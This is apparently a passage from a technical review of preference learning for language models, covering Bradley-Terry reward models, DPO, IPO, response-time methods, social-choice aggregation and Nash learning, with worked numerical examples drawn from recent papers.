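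Their method places an interface between the learning algorithm and the person. The interface stores all the reward functions that fit the person's answers so far. When the algorithm requests the reward for a new attempt, the interface returns the value these functions give if they roughly agree. Otherwise, the person compares the new attempt with a fixed reference attempt many times, and the interface inverts σ to convert the new attempt's share of wins into the difference in reward between the two.

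Their Theorem 4 shows that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with this interface can get as close to the best policy as desired, in as many attempts as if it saw the rewards directly. The number of questions the person must answer depends on how complex the reward function is and how precise the rewards must be, but does not grow with the number of attempts.

The theorem requires the true reward function to be among the candidates, and it requires σ to be known. Wang and colleagues show with an example why the second condition matters. People choose the best of three outcomes over the middle one 70% of the time, the middle over the worst 80%, and the best over the worst about 90%. The logistic curve fits these rates, and so does a curve made of straight segments. Now suppose an agent can take the middle outcome or gamble between the best and the worst. Under the logistic curve,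 the gamble is worth taking if the chance of the best outcome exceeds 62%. Under the other curve, 60% is enough. With a chance of 61%, the right action depends on which curve is true, and the win rates fit both. (The paper prints the gamble's two probabilities the wrong way round, but the example works once they are swapped.)

The curve must also keep rising, because the distances between rewards can be inferred from these choices only if people sometimes pick the worse option. Suppose people always choose the best of three outcomes over the middle one, and the middle one over the worst. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these choices, but so do 1, 0 and −0.5. An even gamble between the best and worst outcomes averages −0.25 under the first set and +0.25 under the second, so the choices don't show whether the gamble is better than the middle outcome, which has a reward of 0 in both.

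Meeting the requirement can take many questions even when the curve never becomes completely flat. Theorem 4's bound on the number of questions grows with 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of σ over the range of possible rewards. The slope of the logistic curve is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at an even split, about 0.01 at 99% and about 0.001 at 99.9%. Extending the range from 99% to 99.9% therefore multiplies the bound by about 100.

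Finally, the interface has to present the same comparison many times and collect independent answers, but a person who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their extension to rankings, where the mathematics would require one person to rank several copies of the same two items independently.

### When nearly everyone agrees

Win rates cannot rise above 100%, so they are a poor measure of large distances between two options' scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, moving from a 99% win rate to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the distance, as much as moving from 50% to 91%. But among 100 raters, the expected number of dissenters falls only from 1 to 0.1. All 100 would agree 37% of the time at a 99% win rate and 90% of the time at 99.9%, so a unanimous result could easily come from either.

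Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, derive how a reward model magnifies small errors in a predicted win rate P. The resulting error in the score difference is larger by a factor of roughly 1/(P(1 − P)), which is 4 at an even split, about 100 at 99% and about 1,000 at 99.9%. They conclude that raters should compare answers that are fairly close in reward. A developer could then measure a large score difference by adding up small ones. For example, five steps, each with a 73% win rate, give a total difference of about 5. This method requires a series of plausible answers between a dangerous dose and a safe one, and it relies on score differences adding up as the model assumes.

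More data would reduce these errors, but it would not answer an objection from Whitfill and Slocum. They describe two comparisons that the better answer wins nearly every time. In the first, the answers differ only in an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry model assigns both comparisons the same importance because their win rates are the same.

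In Thurstone's model, the copy with the spelling mistake may lose so consistently because the spread s is smaller when the two impressions vary together. Suppose each impression has a standard deviation of 1. If the two vary independently, s is 1.41, and an option that is better by 0.33 wins 59% of the time. But two copies of one text share almost everything that could sway a rater, so most of the variation cancels out. With a correlation of 0.99, s falls to 0.14, and the same advantage wins 99% of the time. A win rate therefore measures how easily people can tell which answer is better, which reflects how much better it is only if s is the same for every pair.

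### One label per pair

Most datasets don't contain win rates for individual pairs because, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, they typically include only one comparison of any two answers. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling, where N answers usually produce only N/2 comparisons, with the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. Estimating a separate score for each answer from random pairs would take on the order of N log N comparisons.

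Reward models need fewer judgements of each pair because they generalise across similar pairs. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs, all from different prompts, in which one answer has a factual error and the other does not. If the correct answer wins 950 times, the model can learn that a factual error lowers the reward by ln(950/50), or about 2.9. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can generalise in this way. Its predicted win rates approach the true ones as the data grows, provided the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the numbers that represent each prompt and answer.

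The distances can still be wrong if the model groups pairs that differ in ways it does not detect. Suppose half of the factual errors are serious, so the correct answer wins 99.9% of the time, and half are trivial, so it wins 60%. The true distances are 6.9 and 0.4, with an average of 3.7. The pooled win rate is about 80%, which gives a distance of 1.4. Pooling therefore underestimates the average distance and gives serious and trivial errors the same weight.

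Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, because any increasing transformation of the true reward leaves the best answer unchanged. This is correct for a system that writes several answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, but training a policy to maximise average reward over prompts also requires accurate distances between rewards.

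### The same choices under a different noise law

Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on noise in people's choices to reveal how strong their preferences are. It is unclear when people's mistakes track preference strength, and they think this is especially unlikely for reasoning tasks. A developer would also have to know in advance how mistakes relate to preference strength, and their Theorem 3.4 shows that even this may not be enough.

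In the Bradley-Terry model, the score r is the logarithm of an answer's hidden strength p, and RLHF normally treats r as the utility. For the theorem, Zhao and colleagues instead treat p as the utility, which they call linear scores. Both versions predict the same choices, so no number of comparisons can show which is right.

However, maximising expected r can lead to different actions from maximising expected p. Suppose the coding agent can either fix half of a bug for certain or take an even gamble between a full fix and a broken program. People choose a full fix over a half fix 90% of the time, and a half fix over a broken program 90% of the time. If r is the utility, the full fix, half fix and broken program are worth 4.4, 2.2 and 0, so the gamble is exactly as good as the half fix. If p is the utility, they are worth 81, 9 and 1, so the gamble averages 41, more than four times the value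 of the half fix.

Using linear scores also removes the common unit between prompts. A 99% win rate then means one answer is worth 99 times as much as the other. The win rate would be the same for utilities of 99 and 1 on a medical prompt as for utilities of 0.99 and 0.01 on a question of style.

To see how much utility a policy can lose, suppose a model has 100 strategies and cannot distinguish between 100 equally common groups of queries. Each group has a different best strategy, which beats every other strategy nearly every time. Whatever mixture the trained model uses, it must use at least one group's best strategy no more than 1% of the time. The win rates are consistent with that strategy having a utility of 1 for that group and all other utilities being close to 0. In that case, a model that always used that strategy would obtain about 100 times as much utility as the trained model.

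When possible queries far outnumber strategies and internal representations, Theorem 3.4 gives a loss of at least order m in general for a model with m strategies. This is larger than the √m of Theorem 3.3, even though the algorithm in Theorem 3.4 receives more information, because Theorem 3.4 allows the stakes to be much higher for some queries than for others.

The theorem does not show that linear scores describe raters better than the standard version. This is plausible, since people judge many physical quantities, such as weight and brightness, more by ratios than by differences. To choose between the two versions, though, a developer needs evidence from outside the comparisons, such as choices between lotteries or direct judgements of what an improvement is worth.

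### What the Bradley-Terry model recovers when it is wrong

Raters can also make choices that no set of scores would predict. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out when a dataset fits the Bradley-Terry model and what training produces when it does not.

A dataset fits the Bradley-Terry model if each answer to a prompt can be given a positive number h such that, for every pair, A's wins over B divided by B's wins over A equals h(A)/h(B). The odds then multiply, so if A beats B by 4 to 1 and B beats C by 4 to 1, A must beat C by 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. No such numbers exist if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

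Pukdee and colleagues also prove that the model fits whenever the winning and losing answers to a prompt are statistically independent. The score of an answer is then

r(x, y) = ln( p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x) )

where p₊ is the answer's frequency among winners and p₋ its frequency among losers. The converse holds in a weaker form: any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model could have come from a dataset with this independence.

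A good fit to the Bradley-Terry model is not evidence that the scores measure utility. A developer can create a preference dataset by taking every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one. Bradley-Terry will then fit perfectly, but each answer's score will depend only on how often the two models write it. If the strong model writes an answer ten times as often as the weak one does, that answer's score is ln 10, or about 2.3, regardless of how much people value it.

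Independence is likely to fail when someone produces the winning answer by editing the losing one, as in the pair that differs only by a spelling mistake. Pukdee and colleagues name this as a case where the model may be wrong for the data.

Training still converges when the Bradley-Terry model does not fit the data. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus an average of the KL divergences between the true and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true probabilities under that weighting, so the result depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

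Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 80% of the time. No set of scores fits all three rates, because the first two imply that A should beat C 94% of the time. The best-fitting gap between the scores of A and C then depends on the dataset.

| How often the data compares A with C | Fitted distance from A to C |
|---|---|
| Never | 2.8 |
| As often as each of the other pairs | 1.9 |
| Ten times as often as each of the other pairs | 1.5 |

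People's preferences are the same in all three rows, but a developer who treated the distance as a measure of preference strength would conclude that A's advantage over C was nearly twice as large in the first dataset as in the last.

Pukdee and colleagues checked their result on artificial data with 16 items and known preferences. One set of preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model. The other did not, but the same Bradley-Terry scores fit it best. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached these best-fitting scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set and from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the second, where some error would remain however much data they added.

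The choice of pairs also affects how well a reward model generalises. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts, treating another reward model's choices as correct. Larger score differences did not guarantee more accurate rankings. The model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, had larger score differences than the one trained on SHP, a dataset of Reddit preferences, but was less accurate (74% against 78%). Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's comparisons covering more of the kinds of variation found in the test.

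### Unanimous choices

If A always beats B, the gap between their Bradley-Terry scores is ln(1/0), which is infinite. With one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. The gradient that widens the gap is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the predicted probability that A beats B. It shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so the gap keeps growing during training unless similar pairs with the opposite result counteract it.

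*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that an infinite difference in scores makes the KL penalty ineffective. The best policy multiplies an answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), so an infinite difference reduces the loser's probability to zero for every positive β. A small sample can produce an infinite difference by chance, because it can be unanimous when raters as a whole are not. If 80% of raters prefer A and a developer asks three of them, all three will choose A about half the time.

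*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) finds a further problem with DPO. If each answer has its own adjustable probability and appears in only one comparison, a policy can reach the lowest possible loss by giving every losing answer a probability of zero and every winning answer any probability above zero, however small. The policy could therefore give almost all of its probability to answers that no rater has seen.

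RLHF with a separate reward model is less exposed to this problem than DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that developers regularise the reward model, so it never reaches the infinite scores that would fit the data best. This imperfect fit keeps the policy near the starting model. DPO lacks this protection, although developers can still stop training early.

Their own solution, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes the objective. They show that RLHF and DPO, when the Bradley-Terry model holds, maximise the average of ln(q/(1 − q)) minus the KL penalty, where q is the probability that an answer beats a rival. IPO replaces this expression with q itself, which cannot exceed 1. In training, the method measures how far the policy has shifted from the starting model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one:

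h = ln( π(chosen)/π₀(chosen) ) − ln( π(rejected)/π₀(rejected) )

It then minimises (h − 1/(2β))², so each row has a finite target, which is smaller when β is larger. With β at 0.1 the target is 5, so training raises the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by a factor of about 150 (e^5) and then stops.

Suppose there are only two answers, the starting policy gives each a probability of 50%, and everyone prefers the first. DPO raises the first answer's probability to 100% at any β. IPO raises it to 62% if β is 1 and 99.3% if β is 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this behaviour in simulations with three answers and one comparison of each pair. DPO always converged on the single best answer, while IPO stayed closer to the starting policy when the penalty was stronger. They did not test language models.

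IPO prevents the scores from growing without limit, but it doesn't recover how strongly people prefer one answer to another. It maximises the win rate, so correcting a typo counts as much as correcting a dose if the corrected answer always wins in both cases. In the earlier example of two models and three prompts, IPO would still favour the model with better style.

### Response times

The time a rater takes to choose could also indicate how strong the preference is. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better than when the two are close. Response times take almost no effort to collect, and *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that researchers can often recover them from time stamps, even in experiments designed for other purposes.

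Response times can help when the distribution of the noise is unknown. Suppose that a person finds A better than B by 1 unit of utility on 60% of occasions, and finds B better by 3 units on the other 40%. A wins most of the comparisons, but B is better on average, by 0.6 units. If larger differences produce faster decisions, the choices of B will be quick and the choices of A slow, which exposes the error of ranking A higher. The economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer developed this argument in 2021 and proved that if people choose one option more often and at least as quickly as the other, its average utility is higher, whatever the distribution of the noise.

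Most of the machine-learning work uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence starts at zero and moves up or down at random, with an average drift towards the better option. The person chooses the first option when the evidence reaches an upper limit and the second when it reaches a lower one. A stronger preference means a faster drift. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, set the drift equal to the difference in reward. With the limits at +1 and −1, the win rate follows the Bradley-Terry curve with a distance of twice the drift, and

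drift = (average choice) / (average response time)

where a choice counts as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second. Response times remain informative after win rates have stopped changing.

| Win rate | Drift | Average time, with 1 for an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 99% | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| 99.9% | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| Practically 100% | 10 | 0.10 |

Between 99% and 99.9%, the win rate changes by less than one percentage point, but the average time falls by about a third.

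The formula uses the average time for each pair, but a typical dataset would contain only one time per pair. Sawarni and colleagues first estimate rough rewards and average times across the whole dataset. They then fit the rewards again with a loss function designed to largely cancel small errors in the first estimates. For rewards that are a linear function of an answer's features, they prove that the error of the choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows much more slowly. In the simplest case, with a single unknown distance, their formulas imply that choices alone would require about 11 times as many judgements for the same precision at a win rate of 99%, and about 72 times as many at 99.9%.

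Their method also outperformed choice-only training on synthetic and semi-synthetic benchmarks, including one of preferences between images. Sawarni and colleagues credit earlier work by Li and colleagues (2024) with similar gains in a narrower setting, where the algorithm selects the pairs a person sees and rewards are linear. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a sign of preference strength when training reward models, without estimating their full distribution. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives each rater a different drift and tries to recover the average across raters.

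The method is harder to apply to long text because the recorded time includes reading. Sawarni and colleagues note that reading time is often treated as constant for images but may depend on the text in language tasks. A rater who spends four minutes on two long reports may have decided in seconds. Sawarni and colleagues also show that their loss is not very sensitive to small errors in the assumed reading time, but reading times for chatbot answers can vary far more than decision times. Raters also differ in caution. A cautious rater waits for more evidence, which the model represents as limits further from zero. If the limits are at +a and −a and a is unknown, the method recovers the reward difference divided by a. Raters who took more care over medical prompts would then make the medical differences look smaller.

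Even perfect data on response times would only measure how quickly people can tell two answers apart. A rater can spot a spelling mistake at a glance but may have to look up a drug dose to know it is wrong. The faster response would make the spelling mistake seem more important, whereas win rates alone would at least make the two errors look equal.

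## What do comparisons add up to when people disagree?

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users prefer answer A to answer B by 0.1 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer B by 0.9 units. B is better on average, by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.30 units. A developer who collects comparisons sees only how often people choose A, which depends on how consistently they choose the answer they prefer.

Let each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with that user's own utilities:

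P(the user picks A) = σ( η (u(A) − u(B)) )

Here σ is the logistic function and η measures consistency. If η is 0, people choose at random, and as η grows they more reliably choose the answer they prefer. Most papers use β for this quantity, but β is also the usual letter for the strength of the KL penalty. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, use η to avoid confusion.

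| η | Majority picking A | Minority picking A | Overall win rate of A | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 29% | 43% | B |
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 38% | B |
| 16 | 83% | 0% | 50% | Tie |
| 50 | 99% | 0% | 60% | A |

At η = 5 the comparisons favour B, the better answer, but at η = 50, where users are more consistent, they favour A. When people waver a lot, the logistic curve is almost straight over the relevant range, so the win rate is roughly one half plus η/4 times the average difference in utility, and strong preferences count for more. When people hardly waver, each person contributes one vote, whether they prefer an answer by 0.1 or 0.9.

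More data would not help, because different populations can produce the same win rate. At η = 50, a population in which 60% prefer A by 0.9 and 40% prefer B by 0.1 produces almost the same win rate as the previous one, and slightly changing the proportions makes the two rates identical. Halpern and colleagues note that such pairs of populations exist for every curve that is not a straight line.

### Hidden context

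Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but which the reward model does not receive as input. Examples include the rater's identity, the criteria the rater was following and momentary errors of judgement.

They describe a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users have high incomes and each lose 0.05 units of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 1 unit. Including the information raises average utility by 0.16 units, but 80% of users vote against it. The reward model has no data on who voted, so it gives the information a low score for everyone.

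Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. This happens because training adjusts each answer's score until the share of wins the model predicts for the answer equals its actual share. A higher score means a higher predicted share, so the scores put the answers in the same order as their actual shares. Halpern and colleagues trace this match between predicted and actual shares to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

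Each rater's contribution to an answer's Borda count is the share of alternatives they like less than that answer. This share is a percentile, so it doesn't reflect how much less they like them. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that preference learning therefore tends to give too little weight to very high and very low utilities. They add that this can be an advantage, because a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

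The Borda count ranks answers by average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, except for some unusual distributions. Ordinary slips of judgement may come close to meeting these conditions. The Pell Grant example does not meet them, because a small group has an exceptionally strong interest in one answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for the effect in real data. They used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A reward model trained on the whole dataset gets no information about which criterion applied to each pair. The team tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one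 for 3.7% of the jailbreaks, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness data and 25.1% for one trained on both.

Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer instead of just one. An answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range. The developer can judge each answer by the bottom of its range. In the better of two versions, this cut the failure rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The team tested only the reward models and did not train chatbots with them.

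### What a Borda count favours

An answer can win a Borda count by being acceptable to everyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups of users and summaries of three lengths. The paper also proves that DPO, too, follows the Borda count.

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate against the other two |
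|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

With η at 1, the medium summary narrowly wins, although it has the lowest average utility. Groups 1 and 3 mildly prefer it to a short summary, and groups 2 and 3 mildly prefer it to a long one. The Borda count can also err in the other direction. In Zhao and colleagues' example of competing prompts, it did not select a compromise that had the highest total utility.

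The result also depends on which alternatives the raters see. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally large groups disagree about answers 1 and 2, and answer 2 is better on average. Answer 3 is the worst on average and makes up 2% of the answers in the dataset. Raising its share to 4% moves answer 1 from second place to first, because answer 1 beats answer 3 more often than answer 2 does. This happens even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences.

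Language models make this problem worse because they write the same answer in many slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Procaccia and colleagues in which adding near-copies of one answer to the data can change the scores of all the others. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, which requires the developer to decide when two answers count as similar.

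The Borda result assumes that the reward model can score each answer independently. In practice, one network has to score all of them, and basic guarantees can fail as a result. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a reward model whose scores are a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. Many developers also reduce several votes on a pair to the majority's choice before training. This replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote.

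### Reasons to misreport

Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward dishonest voters. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, A has 6 points, B has 7 and C has 2, so B wins. If two of A's supporters falsely put B last, B drops to 5 points and A wins. In a dataset of comparisons, those two raters would only have to pick C over B whenever they saw the pair.

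Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport, but they did not test whether any do. Contractors paid by the hour have little to gain from misreporting. The incentive is stronger for users whose feedback trains a product they depend on, and for groups that want a chatbot to favour their politics.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study procedures under which nobody can do better by lying, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. One procedure takes a separate vote on each choice between two actions. Another picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. Exaggerating gains nothing in the separate votes because they count only which action a person prefers. Anyone who also wants to collect the strength of preferences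 has to find another protection against lying or go without one.

### Majority cycles

Sometimes no ranking matches all of the majority's choices, even when each rater is consistent. Suppose five raters compare three answers. One ranks them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Three of the five prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, and four prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

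A single score per answer cannot represent the cycle, because A's score would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's. A reward model trained on these preferences, with every pair compared equally often, gives C the highest score and A the lowest.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share the reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 43% |
| B beats C | 60% | 43% |
| C beats A | 80% | 63% |

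The model gets two of the three majorities wrong, but it predicts each answer's overall share of wins correctly. C, for example, wins 40% of its comparisons with B and 80% of those with A, an average of 60%. The model predicts 57% and 63%, which also average 60%. RLHF without a KL penalty would train the policy to always answer C, although three of the five raters prefer B.

### Nash learning from human feedback

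In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which drops the single score. Halpern and colleagues explain it as a game between two policies.

The developer uses the comparisons to train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts how likely a rater is to pick one over the other. The model doesn't have to give each answer its own score, so it can represent the cycle of 60%, 60% and 80%.

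The preference model also makes it possible to compare policies. Let both policies answer the same prompt, and let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a rater prefers the answer from π to the one from π′, averaged over prompts. Nash learning looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all opponents π′, of P(π ≻ π′)

Any policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%. A policy that guarantees 50% always exists if policies can choose randomly among answers. Two such policies playing each other are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can raise its win rate by changing while the other stays the same.

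For the five raters, the solution is to answer A 20% of the time, B 60% and C 20%. An opponent that always answers A faces B 60% of the time and wins 60% of those contests. It faces C 20% of the time and wins 20% of those, and it ties with A the remaining 20% of the time. Counting a tie as half a win, it wins 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.10, or 50%. Opponents that always answer B or always answer C also win 50%.

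With three answers, a computer can solve the game directly. A language model has too many possible answers for that, so developers approximate the solution by self-play, training the policy against its earlier versions. They usually add a KL penalty for both players, which also makes the equilibrium unique.

Without the penalty, the solution is what social choice theorists call a maximal lottery. If one answer beats every other answer by a majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. Nash learning therefore doesn't help with the population at the start of this section. At η = 50, A wins 60% of comparisons, so Nash learning picks A, as RLHF does. Nash learning preserves the pattern of majorities but has no more information than RLHF about how strong people's preferences are.

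### Win rate as the objective

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only measure of a model that comparison data can justify without further assumptions. They set two requirements for such a measure. First, for a single prompt, answer and rival answer, the measure must rise with the answer's probability of winning. Second, when the model, the set of prompts or the opponent is a mixture, the measure must equal the average of its values for the parts, weighted by each part's share of the mixture.

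They prove that every measure meeting these requirements has the form

average of h( probability that the model's answer beats the opponent's )

where h is any increasing function, and the average is over prompts and over both models' answers. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate, which Nash learning uses. If h is the log-odds ln(P/(1 − P)) and the Bradley-Terry model holds, it is equivalent to RLHF's average reward.

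The choice of h strongly affects how much an improvement is worth. Under the ordinary win rate, a rise from 50% to 60% is worth the same as a rise from 89% to 99%, but under the log-odds, the second rise is worth about six times as much. The comparisons don't show which h is right, so this is the problem of preference strength in another form. Zhang and Ranganath also use the same h for every prompt, which rules out giving extra weight to medical questions. A developer who knows that some prompts matter more has good reason to reject that requirement. The theorem is best read as an account of what comparisons can support on their own, and it doesn't guarantee that a model with a high win rate serves people well on average.

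In their experiments, methods that maximise win rate directly did worse than the theory suggested, because they were difficult to train. A training run's success at optimising its objective predicted its final win rate better than the version of the objective it used did.

### How much utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost when people disagree. Their measure is distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method obtains. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, with the same η for everyone. At η = 5, someone choosing between a perfect answer and a worthless one picks the perfect answer 99.3% of the time. The analysis covers one prompt at a time, so any loss comes from disagreement between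 people rather than competition between prompts.

If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

when there are many possible answers. For large η this is practically η/2.

The proof uses an example with one valuable answer among many mediocre ones. Let η be 5, and suppose about 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. The small group almost always picks the special answer, and the large group picks it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel, so every answer wins 50% of its comparisons with every other. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.025, compared with about 0.01 for the others, but a method can't identify it from the data and can only guess. With many answers, it will nearly always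 guess wrong and choose one whose average utility is about 2.5 times lower.

| η | Loss that no method can rule out | Upper limit on RLHF's loss without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 50 | 25 | 625 |

Neither column depends on the number of possible answers. In Zhao and colleagues' theorem for error-free comparisons, the loss grew with the number of strategies, so people's wavering provides useful information. RLHF's true worst case lies between the values in the two columns. For large η, it is at least about η, which is twice the unavoidable loss.

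Nash learning achieves the unavoidable minimum, and the proof is short. Write U for a policy's average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that straight lines can bound the logistic curve closely enough to give, for any two policies,

P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2 ≤ η ( U(π)/4 − c · U(π′) ), where c = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. If π is the Nash policy and π′ is that best policy, the left side is at least zero, so the right side is too. The best policy's utility is therefore at most 1/(4c) times the Nash policy's, which matches the lower bound. The argument works for any limit on the KL divergence from the starting model, because the best policy is subject to the same limit.

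RLHF has no such guarantee under a KL limit. Gölz and colleagues prove this using three answers. The numbers below, with η = 10, fit their construction.

| Group | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,997 people in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 people in 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |

C beats both A and B almost every time. But the three unusual people always prefer B to C, which is enough for B to win about 3.5 in 10,000 comparisons against C, while A wins about 2.7. If C appears in the data 10,000 times as often as A or B, the reward model learns about A and B almost entirely from their rare wins against C. It therefore gives B the higher score, even though A beats B in 73% of direct comparisons.

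This would be harmless if the policy could answer C, but a KL limit can prevent that. Suppose the starting model answers A half the time, B half the time, and C almost never. A KL limit of ln 2 lets the policy choose freely between A and B, but does not let it raise C's probability noticeably. RLHF moves the policy to B, which has an average utility of 0.0003. Answering A would have given nearly 0.1, more than 300 times as much. Nash learning would compare A with B directly and pick A.

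In constructions of this kind, the loss grows exponentially with η. If the dataset pairs particular answers with particular rivals, instead of drawing both independently, the loss has no limit that depends only on η. Gölz and colleagues note that this may affect Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models with the same Bradley-Terry fit, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

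### When the data match the starting model

The example depends on raters mostly seeing an answer that the starting model almost never writes. Gölz and colleagues acknowledged this and left open how RLHF performs when the answers in the data come from the starting model.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues largely answered that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026). Haghtalab is an author of both papers. They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off scores beyond a set limit. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the starting model. In what they call a representative regime of KL penalties, the distortion is of order η × B, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the data come from the starting model, the distortion is of order η, the best possible up to a constant factor. The paper's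 lay summary describes the loss from a mismatch between the data and the starting model as unavoidable but relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

The two papers are consistent, because the mismatch in the example with answers A, B and C is enormous, so a bound of order η × B allows a very large loss. Together they suggest that the source of the answers matters more than the choice between RLHF and Nash learning. A developer who asks raters to compare fresh samples from the model about to be trained is close to the favourable case, but one who reuses a public dataset of other models' answers may not be. Even in the favourable case, the guarantee allows a loss proportional to η, so RLHF can still choose A over B in the population split 60% to 40%.

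### Stronger assumptions and more information

The loss is unavoidable when people can disagree in any way. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) instead assumes that disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for every person whose utilities lie some distance above the average, another person's lie equally far below it. Under this assumption, an answer that wins more than half of its comparisons with another also has the higher average utility.

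Standard training can still go wrong under this assumption, because one scoring function has to fit many pairs at once. Aouad and colleagues show that when the features of the answers follow a normal distribution, RLHF learns a weighted average of people's preferences, in which each person's weight depends on the average of P(1 − P) over that person's choices. That average is close to zero for someone whose choices are nearly certain, so people with strong preferences count for less.

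The sign estimator changes only the loss function. It chooses the scores that agree with as many recorded choices as possible, rather than fitting win rates, so a pair with a 99% win rate does not need a larger score gap than a pair with a 70% win rate. If utility is a weighted sum of known features and the comparisons cover enough combinations of them, the estimator recovers the average person's weights up to a common multiplier. Those weights would determine the relative distances between options as well as their order, but the distances come from the assumed formula, not from the strength of anyone's choices.

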